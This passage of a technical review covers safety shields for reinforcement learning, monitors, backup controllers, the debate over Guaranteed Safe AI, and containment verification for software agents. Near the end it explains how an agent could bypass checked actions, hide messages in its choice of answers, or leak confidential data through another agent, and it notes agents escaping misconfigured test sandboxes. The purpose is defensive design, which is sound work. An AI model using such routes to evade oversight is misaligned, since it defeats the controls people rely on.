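*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, June 2026) drops that assumption. Its shield works on a robust MDP and gives the agent a risk budget for the whole run. With each action, the agent must assign a budget to every possible next state. An unsafe state needs a budget of 1, and any other state needs at least the lowest risk achievable from there. The shield accepts the choice if the average of these budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities in the model, is no higher than the current budget.

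For the robot, suppose 100 slips in 1,000 attempts put the slip probability between 0.082 and 0.120 with 95 percent confidence. With a budget of 0.15, "ahead" uses up 0.12 in the worst case. If the robot doesn't fall, its remaining budget is 0.03/0.88, or about 0.034, which isn't enough for another "ahead" at the next cell. The robot can still go "ahead" with a probability of 28 percent and "away" otherwise, because 0.28 × 0.12 is just under 0.034. Its risk over the whole run stays within 0.15.

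The main theorems are that the shield is sound and optimal. Soundness means that every policy the shield allows is safe in every environment in the model. Optimality means that for every policy that is safe in all of those environments, the shield allows one that earns the same reward. Optimality requires computing the worst-case risks exactly. If the shield observes only a simplified version of the state, the history of simplified states must also determine the history of real states.

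This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the agent has to reveal its plans for states it may never visit. In the two-room example, it must divide the budget before the coin flip, say 0.3 for room A and 0 for room B.

If the engineer learns the ranges from data, the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence as the ranges. To learn them, the engineer needs a simulator that can try every action in every state, and must know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any transition can have. Learning in simulation avoids putting the real system at risk, but the ranges then describe the simulator rather than the real system.

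Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the limit. When a robust shield could be built, it met the limit, and its rewards approached those of a shield with a perfect model as the samples increased. A shield built from the most likely probabilities often got higher rewards but frequently violated the limit at small and medium sample sizes. Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so these tests support the guarantee less strongly than the theorem does.

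The ranges protect against estimation errors but not against changes in the environment. On the wet floor, the slip probability of 0.2 lies outside the range of 0.082 to 0.120, so the theorem doesn't apply. Collecting more data on a dry floor narrows the range and leaves it even further from 0.2. The engineer could extend the range to 0.2 by hand, but with a budget of 0.15, the robot might then not be allowed to go "ahead" even when the floor is dry.

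### Updating the shield during learning

An engineer without a simulator has to collect data on the real system, where every mistake has real consequences. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that starts with no data and a very cautious shield. The agent learns under this shield for 1,000 episodes while a program counts the outcomes of the agent's actions. The program then estimates a range for each transition probability and computes a new shield, and the cycle repeats.

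In the standard setting, the shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95 percent probability, assuming the worst probabilities in the ranges. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest action and any others within one percentage point of it.

A shield can remain overly cautious because it blocks harmless actions that nobody has tried, along with those known to be risky, and a blocked action produces no data that could clear it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action, unchecked by the shield, in 5 percent of steps. In two of the five test environments, the agent missed better routes when its random actions also had to pass the shield. But the chance of at least one unchecked action in a 100-step episode is more than 99 percent, so the method doesn't guarantee safety during training. Brorholt and colleagues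 don't prove a safety theorem for it.

The safety of the final policies was measured over 100 repetitions in each environment. In one environment, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and had a 40.1 percent chance of an accident. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and had no accidents. When the task was to visit checkpoints near a gravity well, a longer lookahead reduced the chance of an accident from 47.1 to 1.5 percent, but the average reward dropped from 24.6 to 1.2.

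In an aircraft-avoidance task, the final policies had an 8.3 percent chance of an unsafe episode, above the shield's 5 percent limit. The agent had flown its first reasonably safe route so often that the range for that route was narrow, which made it look safer than routes with less data. The shield usually found no action that met the limit and fell back on the safest available. Updating the shield more often didn't help, as the chance rose to 12.9 percent with an update every 250 episodes and fell to 7.0 percent with one every 2,000.

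The shield is adaptive in that it updates its knowledge of the environment, but the method assumes that the environment itself stays the same. The engineer must know all the states and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Counting transitions can't reveal a new kind of event, such as a door that locks behind the robot, because the model has no transition for it.

Even a change in a known probability takes a long time to show up in the counts. After 1,000 attempts on the dry floor, the robot would need almost 500 more on the wet floor before the upper end of its 95 percent range passed 0.15. It would slip in about a hundred of those. If the program used only the latest 200 attempts, it would react much sooner, but the range would be so wide that the shield would often block the action on a dry floor too.

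### Relying on a backup policy

Some shields learn a second policy, the backup policy, trained only for safety. In RECREG, the method by Goodall and Belardinelli that gives each step its own risk allowance, the shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy. If that risk is within the allowance, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The learning algorithm assigns rejected actions a value of zero so that the main policy doesn't keep choosing high-reward actions that the shield will block.

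The method has three modes. The first uses known transition probabilities and offers a guarantee from the first training step. Of the other two, one estimates the probabilities and the other estimates the risks directly. Both assume that any unacceptable danger becomes visible within some number of steps H. A car that is too close to stop, for instance, hits the obstacle within a bounded time. The example of the two roads shows what can happen if H is too small.

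When the probabilities are estimated, the number of times the agent must have tried each action in each state is proportional to

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A|·|S|/δ),

where ε′ is the permitted error in the risk, δ is the chance that the estimate is wrong, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With H = 100, ε′ = 0.01, δ = 0.05, 400 states and four actions, this comes to about 400 billion, before a constant factor. The formula explains why the guarantee isn't available early in training.

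The theorem about the total risk also needs a correction. It requires the backup policy's risk at the start to be below the overall limit, and the step allowances to add up to no more than that limit. But a run can include both risks, so their total can exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 percent, divided equally over ten steps. The first step is unavoidably fatal with probability 0.9 percent, and each of the other nine offers an optional action with a risk of 0.09 percent. The shield allows all nine actions, and the total risk is about 1.7 percent. The limit holds if the sum of the starting risk and the allowances is below it.

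In tests with known probabilities, RECREG earned more reward than an earlier budget shield in all four environments. In a grid world with bombs, its average return was 26.3 compared with 19.0, and both shields met the 99 percent safety requirement within measurement error. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to the budget shield requiring the agent to choose a budget for every possible next state, which makes learning harder. The learning algorithm may therefore fail to find the best safe policy even if the shield allows it.

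Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, do without a model altogether. A neural network called a critic estimates the lowest future cost after each action, and the shield mixes in enough of the backup action to keep the expected cost within a budget. If the critic's error is at most Δ everywhere and γ is the discount factor for costs, the expected discounted cost exceeds the budget by at most

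2Δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 permits an excess of 10, which is as large as the whole cost limit in four of the six test tasks. In these simulated robot tasks, PROSH mostly kept the average cost below the limit, even during training, and violations were small and occasional. The proof that the shield still allows the best policy covers only environments without randomness. Because the budget limits only the average cost, individual runs can be much worse.

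### Rules that contain the changing quantity

A shield can adapt to change without relearning everything if its safety rule includes the quantity that varies. Brorholt and colleagues cite *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Laurent, 2025) for a shield that adapts to a changing environment if the engineer can write down the environment's dynamics.

The principle can be illustrated with the hallway car, assuming that it has brakes. It drives at speed v towards an obstacle, can brake with strength b, and makes a new decision every T seconds. Driving on at the same speed is safe if the distance to the obstacle is at least

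vT + v² / (2b).

The first term is the distance covered before the next decision, and the second is the braking distance. One proof covers every value of the braking strength b, so at run time the shield only has to insert a lower limit on its current value. At 2.4 metres per second and ten decisions a second, the car needs 0.72 metres to stop if b is 6 metres per second squared, and 1.68 metres if a wet floor reduces b to 2.

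The proof remains valid as b changes, but the guarantee also requires the correct limit to be inserted for b. If that limit comes from measurements, the guarantee is no more certain than the measurements. Effects missing from the formula, such as a slope, can invalidate the rule.

The repairs differ in what they take for granted.

| Shield | What the engineer needs beforehand | What it does not cover |
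|---|---|---|
| Online shield for a known MDP | every transition probability | errors in those probabilities |
| Robust shield | samples of every action in every state, plus the possible transitions or their smallest probability | probabilities outside the learned ranges |
| Adaptive shield | all states and possible transitions, in an environment that stays the same | new events, changing probabilities, random exploration |
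| Shield from a parametric proof | equations that contain the changing quantity, and reliable limits on it | effects missing from the equations |
| RECREG | the transition probabilities, or a time within which danger shows | early training, if the probabilities are unknown |
| PROSH | no model, but an accurate critic | individual runs with high costs |

All of them also need reliable information about the state. A shield that measured distance with the laser from the 2019 experiments would have treated a shiny wall as open space, as the policy did.

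### Checking whether the model still fits

A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines such a monitor with a theorem prover. As long as the observations fit the verified model, the learner may choose only actions that the proof covers. When an observation contradicts the model, the safety guarantee no longer holds, and the learner tries to steer the system back to states where the model applies.

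Their *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends this to several candidate models. The learner takes only actions that are safe in every candidate, and drops a candidate once an observation contradicts it. This is safe if one of the candidates is correct, and the learner can take more actions as it rules out the others. But in the lobby, where the door that is safe in one building leads to the staircase in the other, no action is safe in both models, so the learner can never make the observation that would tell them apart.

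A single observation can refute a model that rules it out. If the model states that full braking always slows the car by at least 0.6 metres per second in a tenth of a second, one accurate measurement of a slowdown of 0.2 metres per second over that time refutes it. An estimated probability of slipping is harder to refute, because a slip can happen whether the probability is 0.1 or 0.2. If the true probability is 0.2, it takes about 100 attempts on average for the evidence to favour 0.2 over 0.1 by a hundred to one. Beside the stairwell, about twenty of those attempts would end in a fall. The robot can collect the same evidence harmlessly in the middle of the room, provided that the floor is equally slippery everywhere.

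Once the monitor has detected a change, the system can switch to a controller verified for the new conditions. The Simplex architecture, a forerunner of shielding, does this with one efficient but unverified controller and one simple, verified one. The system must switch while the verified controller can still keep it safe. With several verified controllers, such as one for dry floors and one for wet floors, the system's state at the switch must lie in the next controller's safe region. The same condition applies to the interface between two modules, but here changes in the environment determine when the switch happens.

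### When the change comes too late

The wet floor may leave the hallway car with no safe action. On a dry floor, the rule permits a speed of 2.4 metres per second at one metre from an obstacle. If the floor turns wet at that point, the braking distance is 1.44 metres, and the car will hit the obstacle even if the monitor detects the change immediately. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for states outside the safe region, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action. Braking would slow the car to about 1.3 metres per second at impact, but it would no longer guarantee safety.

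The car can avoid this situation by always keeping the 1.68 metres it would need on a wet floor, or by driving more slowly. At 1.5 metres per second, it can stop within about 0.71 metres on a wet floor, so the dry-floor distance of 0.72 metres is enough in both conditions. But driving at that speed makes it more than a third slower, even if the floor is never wet.

Advance warning would make most of this caution unnecessary. On a dry floor, the car needs about 0.53 metres to react and slow down from 2.4 to 1.5 metres per second. A sensor that detects a wet patch from further away than that would let the car drive at full speed everywhere else. The guarantee would then depend on the sensor detecting every wet patch, and on the floor not becoming wet under the car.

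## What is missing before such guarantees extend to general deployment?

Every guarantee described so far requires an engineer to state in advance how the environment may behave. General deployment means operating in homes, on public roads and on the internet, where nobody can list everything that might happen. In February 2025, researchers in formal methods, control and machine learning met at a US National Science Foundation workshop to discuss unsolved problems. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), notes that verification tools can't handle large systems, statistical guarantees break down when conditions shift, and run-time monitors can't access the true state of the world. It also recommends that engineers state their model assumptions explicitly, because a system can fail when one of them is false.

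### The dispute over world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims to extend verification to AI systems far more capable than a racing-car controller. A world model would describe mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification would state which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would check that the system satisfies the specification in the model. This structure matches the system, environment and property that Seshia, a co-author, described in 2017. The proposal is more ambitious because the world model has to include every future effect that matters for the specification, and the specification should reflect how much risk society accepts.

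The guarantee can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time increases. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee. An AI system may have a hidden trigger that no practical test would find, and users got round ChatGPT's restrictions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. A powerful AI system would also create situations that never came up in testing, so they advise developers to assume that conditions will shift.

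Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to prove that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the physics of landing or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to about 40 percent.

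Dickson thinks many of the threats that worry AI researchers are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Measuring the starting conditions would be just as hard. Google researchers needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

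A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he had chosen a much harder problem than the one under discussion. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens would be far easier, since it doesn't require simulating a body, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list of pathogens. In another reply, Martinez Suñe pointed out that the proposal doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, since the specification may allow a small probability of harm.

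Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. He also considers neural networks with billions of parameters far too large for formal tools. The largest control loop verified for the racing car had about 730 neurons.

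*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, answers both critics. It concedes that no model is a perfect copy of the world, but argues that a model only needs to be sound, meaning that every claim in it is true. For instance, a model can include the true claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature.

The same idea can work for people. Nobody can predict where a person in a hallway will walk, but it may be safe to assume they move no faster than 2 metres per second. At 2.4 metres per second on a dry floor, the hallway car takes half a second and 0.72 metres to stop, including its reaction time. The person can cover one metre in that time, so if the car always starts to brake while they are at least 1.72 metres apart, it will stop before they meet. The only thing this proof assumes about the person is their top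 speed, so it no longer applies if they run.

A commenter on the reply asked how to construct such a limit for an AI system that might exploit human psychology. Nobody knows of an equivalent to a top speed for what people may do after reading a persuasive message. A model that allowed every possible reaction would be sound, but no message could pass the check.

In his own comment, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. He complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but argue for the importance of their work by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He also said that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection is right about an unconditional guarantee, but the co-author proposes a conditional one. The monitor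 checks the condition by comparing observations with the model's predictions, and a backup controller takes over if they diverge.

The reply's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulator that models the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The spring model has no certified error bound, but a monitor could detect when the ball behaves differently from the simulation. Because physical quantities like these can be measured and bounded, the two sides are much closer on robots than on social effects, which have no comparable measurement.

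*Epistemic Traps* (2026) raises a different objection, about systems that keep learning. Dalrymple and colleagues verify a fixed policy against a fixed model, but a learning agent whose model cannot represent the truth may settle into unsafe behaviour that more data will not correct. *Epistemic Traps* therefore proposes calling a system safe only if every behaviour that persists in the long run is safe.

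The robot near the stairwell would face such a trap if its model used a single slip probability for the whole floor. Suppose it slips on 2 percent of steps in the middle of the room and 20 percent beside the stairwell, where it takes one step in a hundred. Its estimate would settle at about 2.2 percent, so a shield with a 5 percent threshold would allow the dangerous step every time. Further data would only increase the model's statistical confidence in the wrong estimate.

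### Models that the system writes itself

If engineers can't describe an open world in advance, the agent might build its own model as it goes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, February 2026) proposes combining learned world models with synthesis, which automatically constructs policies from a model and a specification. Its example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse.

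When the robot enters an unfamiliar area, a large language model (LLM) proposes a specification or divides the task into subtasks. It then writes a short program that describes how the new area behaves, in a language that existing verification tools can read. A verifier checks the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples, which the LLM uses to revise the program. A planner or learning algorithm then derives a policy for one subtask from the revised program. The robot runs the policy and collects new data, and the cycle repeats. If somebody blocks a corridor, for instance, the LLM rewrites the specification and the program, and the robot plans a route around the obstruction.

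The verifier can find contradictions between the program and the specification, but detecting errors in how the program describes the warehouse requires data from the warehouse. If the LLM leaves out the fact that forklifts cross a certain aisle, the program is still consistent with the specification and the proof succeeds, but the robot may drive into a forklift.

Delgrange's main protection is to track how reliable the model is in each place. A robot trained in the main corridor may discover a shortcut that its model predicts is safe because no forklift has appeared there yet. The verifier should mark this route as uncertified. Even 20 trips without a forklift would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the risk of meeting one is below about 14 percent.

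A second protection, called safe policy improvement, keeps every world model that is consistent with the data. The agent may adopt a new policy only if that policy is at least as good as the old one in all of these models. This prevents the agent from getting worse, but it may still replace a policy that crashes in 5 percent of runs with another that does the same. The method also needs a lot of data and works mainly for small, finite models. Delgrange reports that a version for deep reinforcement learning has theorems but no practical algorithm that plans with the world model.

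His paper is a research agenda without experiments. It acknowledges that an LLM may write inconsistent programs, that repeated verification may be too slow, and that errors in the model or specification may grow from one cycle to the next.

*Algebraic World Model* (October 2026) reports a working program for a much simpler setting. It learns the rules of puzzle-like environments by acting in them, then writes the rules in Lean, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. If a proven prediction turns out to be false, one of the learned rules must be wrong, because Lean has already checked the reasoning. The program can then explore further to correct the rule. The test environments had separate, countable actions and immediate, visible results. The program has not yet been tested with hidden state, delayed feedback or randomness, all of which are present in the warehouse.

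*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish a world model's safety, since errors can also enter through memory, planning, execution or later updates. High overall accuracy can also hide errors in the dynamics. If the delivery robot takes one step in a thousand on the shortcut, its model can be wrong about all of those steps and still be 99.9 percent accurate.

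### A funding programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme on such methods (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). Its first director, Dalrymple, expected in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) that people would eventually build auditable models that "comprehensively capture" the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that a verified "gatekeeper" could check the output of powerful AI systems in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

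ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained why the agency had cancelled £18 million of work on specialised machine learning. General-purpose models were improving faster than expected, so Dalrymple thought many of the required abilities would soon exist anyway. ARIA put the money into software tools for modelling and proof instead. In May 2026, the new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

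The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA is looking for teams that use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then attack the software. An earlier US programme put formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, on a crewed helicopter, where they withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. Those proofs took a great deal of human labour, which ARIA hopes AI can reduce.

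Software is a good place to start because people wrote its rules and don't have to discover them, as they would for a street. Ammann attributes the change to urgency and faster AI progress, not to doubts about world models. Physical systems remain on the list of later applications, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller certified together. But the programme ends in 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will fund another round of applications before then. It may finish without testing the claim that critics dispute most, that a sound model of an open environment is possible.

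### Places that no module covers

In the modular methods for racing cars and labyrinths, engineers chose the modules by hand. Delgrange would let an LLM propose the division. That is acceptable if the verifier has a correct model of the environment, because a bad proposal then only wastes time. For example, the LLM might divide a warehouse into aisles and junctions, and verification might show that the robot leaves an aisle too fast for the next junction. The LLM could then add a module that slows the robot down. But if the same LLM also wrote the model of the junction, the proof relies on that model without an independent check of what happens there.

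However good the division is, the system must detect when it enters a place that no module covers. The simplest monitor checks whether the current state lies in the entry region of some module. That check requires the true state, but the hallway car has only its laser readings, in which a shiny surface can look like open space. If a covered place and an uncovered one can produce exactly the same readings, no monitor that uses only those readings can distinguish them. A second type of sensor can help if the same surface doesn't cause errors in its readings too.

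Even when the readings differ, a monitor can raise false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second and is wrong once in a thousand checks stops the car every 100 seconds on average. To raise at most one false alarm in an eight-hour shift, it can be wrong only once in 288,000 checks. Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the car reacts. If the errors were independent, this would make false alarms extremely rare, but successive laser scans are so similar that one error is often followed by another. Waiting for the two extra scans also lets the car travel another 48 centimetres into the unfamiliar place.

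Once the monitor raises a real alarm, the system needs something safe to do. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the black-box Simplex architecture, a variant of the scheme with an unverified and a verified controller. The architecture first identifies the recoverable states, from which a simple backup controller can still keep the system safe. The advanced controller may act only while the system will remain recoverable over the next couple of steps.

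Suppose the hallway car is driving at 2.4 metres per second, 90 centimetres from an obstacle. Its backup controller brakes fully and needs 48 centimetres to stop the car. After one more step, the car will be 66 centimetres from the obstacle and can still stop. After two, it will be 42 centimetres away, which is too close to stop. The backup controller therefore takes over at the next step and stops the car with 18 centimetres to spare. The check looks only two steps ahead, so it doesn't require a proof about the advanced controller's long-term behaviour.

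In an unfamiliar place, the model behind the backup controller may also be wrong. The backup is useful only if it relies on fewer assumptions than the main controller. Braking requires grip but no knowledge of the corridor's shape, so it could still work at a 100-degree corner but might fail on an icy floor. Some systems also have no simple safe action. The hallway car can stand still, but an aircraft can't, and a car that stops on a railway crossing may be in more danger than before. Participants in the NSF workshop also warned that worst-case methods in general could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. Their open questions included how to design systems that degrade gracefully.

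When a person has to take over, a backup controller must keep the system safe until they do. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres if its driver needs ten seconds to look up and take control. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting the period of operation instead. The system receives permission to run for a fixed time, and it shuts down or enters a safe mode if it can't be verified again before that time ends. This limits how far conditions can drift between checks, but a sudden change, such as a forklift appearing, can still happen one second after a check.

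### Certification and the operational design domain

Aviation and road-vehicle engineers already limit their promises to an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the hallway car, this could be dry indoor hallways 1.5 metres wide, with corners of 90 or 120 degrees and no other traffic.

A guarantee covers the whole domain only if the model includes every condition that the domain allows. The description above is too broad, because it would include the hallway with shiny surfaces where verified controllers crashed. The domain would have to exclude surfaces that deflect the laser, and someone would have to inspect each hallway for them. Conditions also have to be measured against each of the domain's limits while the car is running, or the car may leave the domain undetected.

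The domain specifies which conditions are allowed but usually not how often each occurs, and a PAC guarantee depends on those frequencies. For the taxiing aircraft that Watson and colleagues studied, the error probability over two scenarios was at most 3 percent in bright conditions and 55 percent in the dark, if the aircraft started near the centreline. The average error probability would be up to about 8 percent at an airport where a tenth of the runs take place in the dark and up to 29 percent at one where half do, although both airports lie within the same domain. Restricting the domain to bright conditions would lower the bound to 3 percent at both.

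Road test results depend on the domain too. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. This gives only 63 percent confidence that the car fails less than once in a million miles, and 95 percent confidence would take three million miles without a failure. The environment could also change while the written domain stays the same. They add that the result may stop being valid if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

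Safety engineers often add redundant components to reach very low failure rates. If a laser and a camera each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and they fail independently, both miss one in a million. If fog blinds both of them for one obstacle in 10,000, the combined failure rate is at least a hundred times higher. Excluding fog from the operating domain removes this shared cause, but only if the car can detect fog before the sensors are blinded.

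Existing standards were not written for policies like these. Control engineers have traditionally shown that a system stays within a known safe set under normal conditions. *Science of Safe AI* calls for new ways to certify systems in which learned perception and control are closely connected. The current efforts it names include UL 4600 for autonomous driving, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI, a roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration, and a joint taxonomy for AI in aviation from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, while the taxonomy defines terms and the roadmap sets out future work.

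The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that learn from data sets and stop learning before approval. It excludes reinforcement learning and systems that keep learning in use. The second exclusion makes technical sense because every update creates a new policy, so the tests and proofs for the old one no longer apply.

A shield could avoid this problem. Its safety proof doesn't depend on the policy, so a regulator could in principle approve a fixed shield and allow the policy behind it to change. The approval would cover safety but not performance, since an updated policy might propose so many unsafe actions that the shield keeps the car stopped. An adaptive shield would lose part of this advantage because its own updates would also need approval.

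### What would a specification be for a general-purpose agent?

A general-purpose robot or software agent has no short list of tasks from which an engineer could derive a domain. Many such systems now run on large neural networks trained partly by reinforcement learning. In principle, a Markov decision process could describe them. For an agent that works on a computer, the state would include the computer's files, the contents of every server the agent can reach, and what the people who read its messages know and intend. The agent's actions include writing text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-token messages, so no method can examine the actions one by one.

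Specifications are just as difficult because safety depends on context, as participants in the NSF workshop agreed. A robot that spills water does little harm in a laboratory but may endanger a person who needs assistance at home. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formal definitions of harm based on theories of causation, and Ammann suggests limiting how much an action may increase the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Both approaches still require a model that predicts the harm.

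For a household robot, engineers can specify some physical limits without solving this problem. A rule might require that the arm never move faster than 25 centimetres per second when a person is within one metre. The state then needs only the arm's speed and the distance to the nearest person, and a shield can enforce the rule whatever action the large network outputs. The rule depends on a sensor that reliably detects people. It also can't prevent the robot from fetching cleaning fluid instead of medicine, because it limits the arm's speed, not which object the robot picks up. According to *Science of Safe AI*, formal tools often can't check properties like this because nobody has a mathematical expression for them.

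The most developed proofs for software agents cover the restrictions placed on an agent rather than its reasoning. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends verifying that an agent can operate only within approved systems, that access controls determine what it can read and write, and that limits on sending data out work. These are properties of ordinary software, which people designed and can inspect. The agenda also predicts that AI coding tools will make such proofs easier to produce, though it doesn't claim that the proofs would remove every risk.

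*Containment Verification* (2026) applies this idea to the agent's actions. The agent can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of typed actions, such as "send a message" with a recipient and a text, and a verified program checks each one. For example, a proof can cover the rule that an agent must not send anything outside the company after reading a confidential file. The program tracks whether the agent has read such a file and, once it has, blocks every message to an outside address.

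With 20 types of action and two possible values for that fact, a verifier has 40 cases to check. In each case, it shows that if the rule held before the action, the rule still holds afterward. The number of cases doesn't depend on the size of the neural network or on how the agent phrases its messages. However, the rule also blocks harmless messages, such as a reply to a customer about opening hours.

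The proof requires that the agent have no way to affect the outside world except through actions that are checked. If the agent can run arbitrary programs, one of them could open its own network connection and bypass the check. *Containment Verification* therefore recommends combining the proof with sandboxing, which isolates the agent's programs from other systems. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that the environment keeps those programs isolated. In 2026, AI developers disclosed cases in which agents under test reached real systems because the test environment was misconfigured.

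The proof itself has two further gaps. It covers a formal description of the program, not the Python code that runs, and a rule can hold in that description only because the situation it governs never occurs there. For example, if the description contains no action for outside messages, the verifier will accept the rule about confidential files even though the real program leaves such messages unchecked. The paper proposes an additional test that each rule concerns a situation that can occur in the description.

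Even a flawless boundary doesn't constrain the meaning of what passes through it. An email with false medical advice has the same type as an email with correct advice. To block the false advice, the specification would have to define what counts as false medical advice. The paper leaves such problems to methods that work directly on the model's output.

An agent can also hide a message in its choice among permitted answers. If 1,024 solutions to a problem are equally acceptable, the choice can convey ten bits of information. Over 100 such problems, that adds up to 1,000 bits, enough for a short sentence. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The agent can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Few emails, programs or travel plans have only one correct version, so the paper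 also considers a looser rule that limits how much information the choice can carry.

Guarantees for individual agents can fail to protect a group when the agents pass information to each other. Suppose one agent reads a confidential file and passes the contents to a second agent inside the company. The second agent has never opened the file, so its own boundary allows it to send the contents to an outside address without either agent breaking the rule. Engineers can repair this by attaching the record of confidential reading to every internal message, so that the restriction also applies to the second agent. Each agent's guarantee then satisfies the next agent's assumption, as with the racing car's segments. This works within one company, where every agent can run behind the same kind of boundary, but on the open internet an agent also deals with agents built by other people, which may ignore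 the record.
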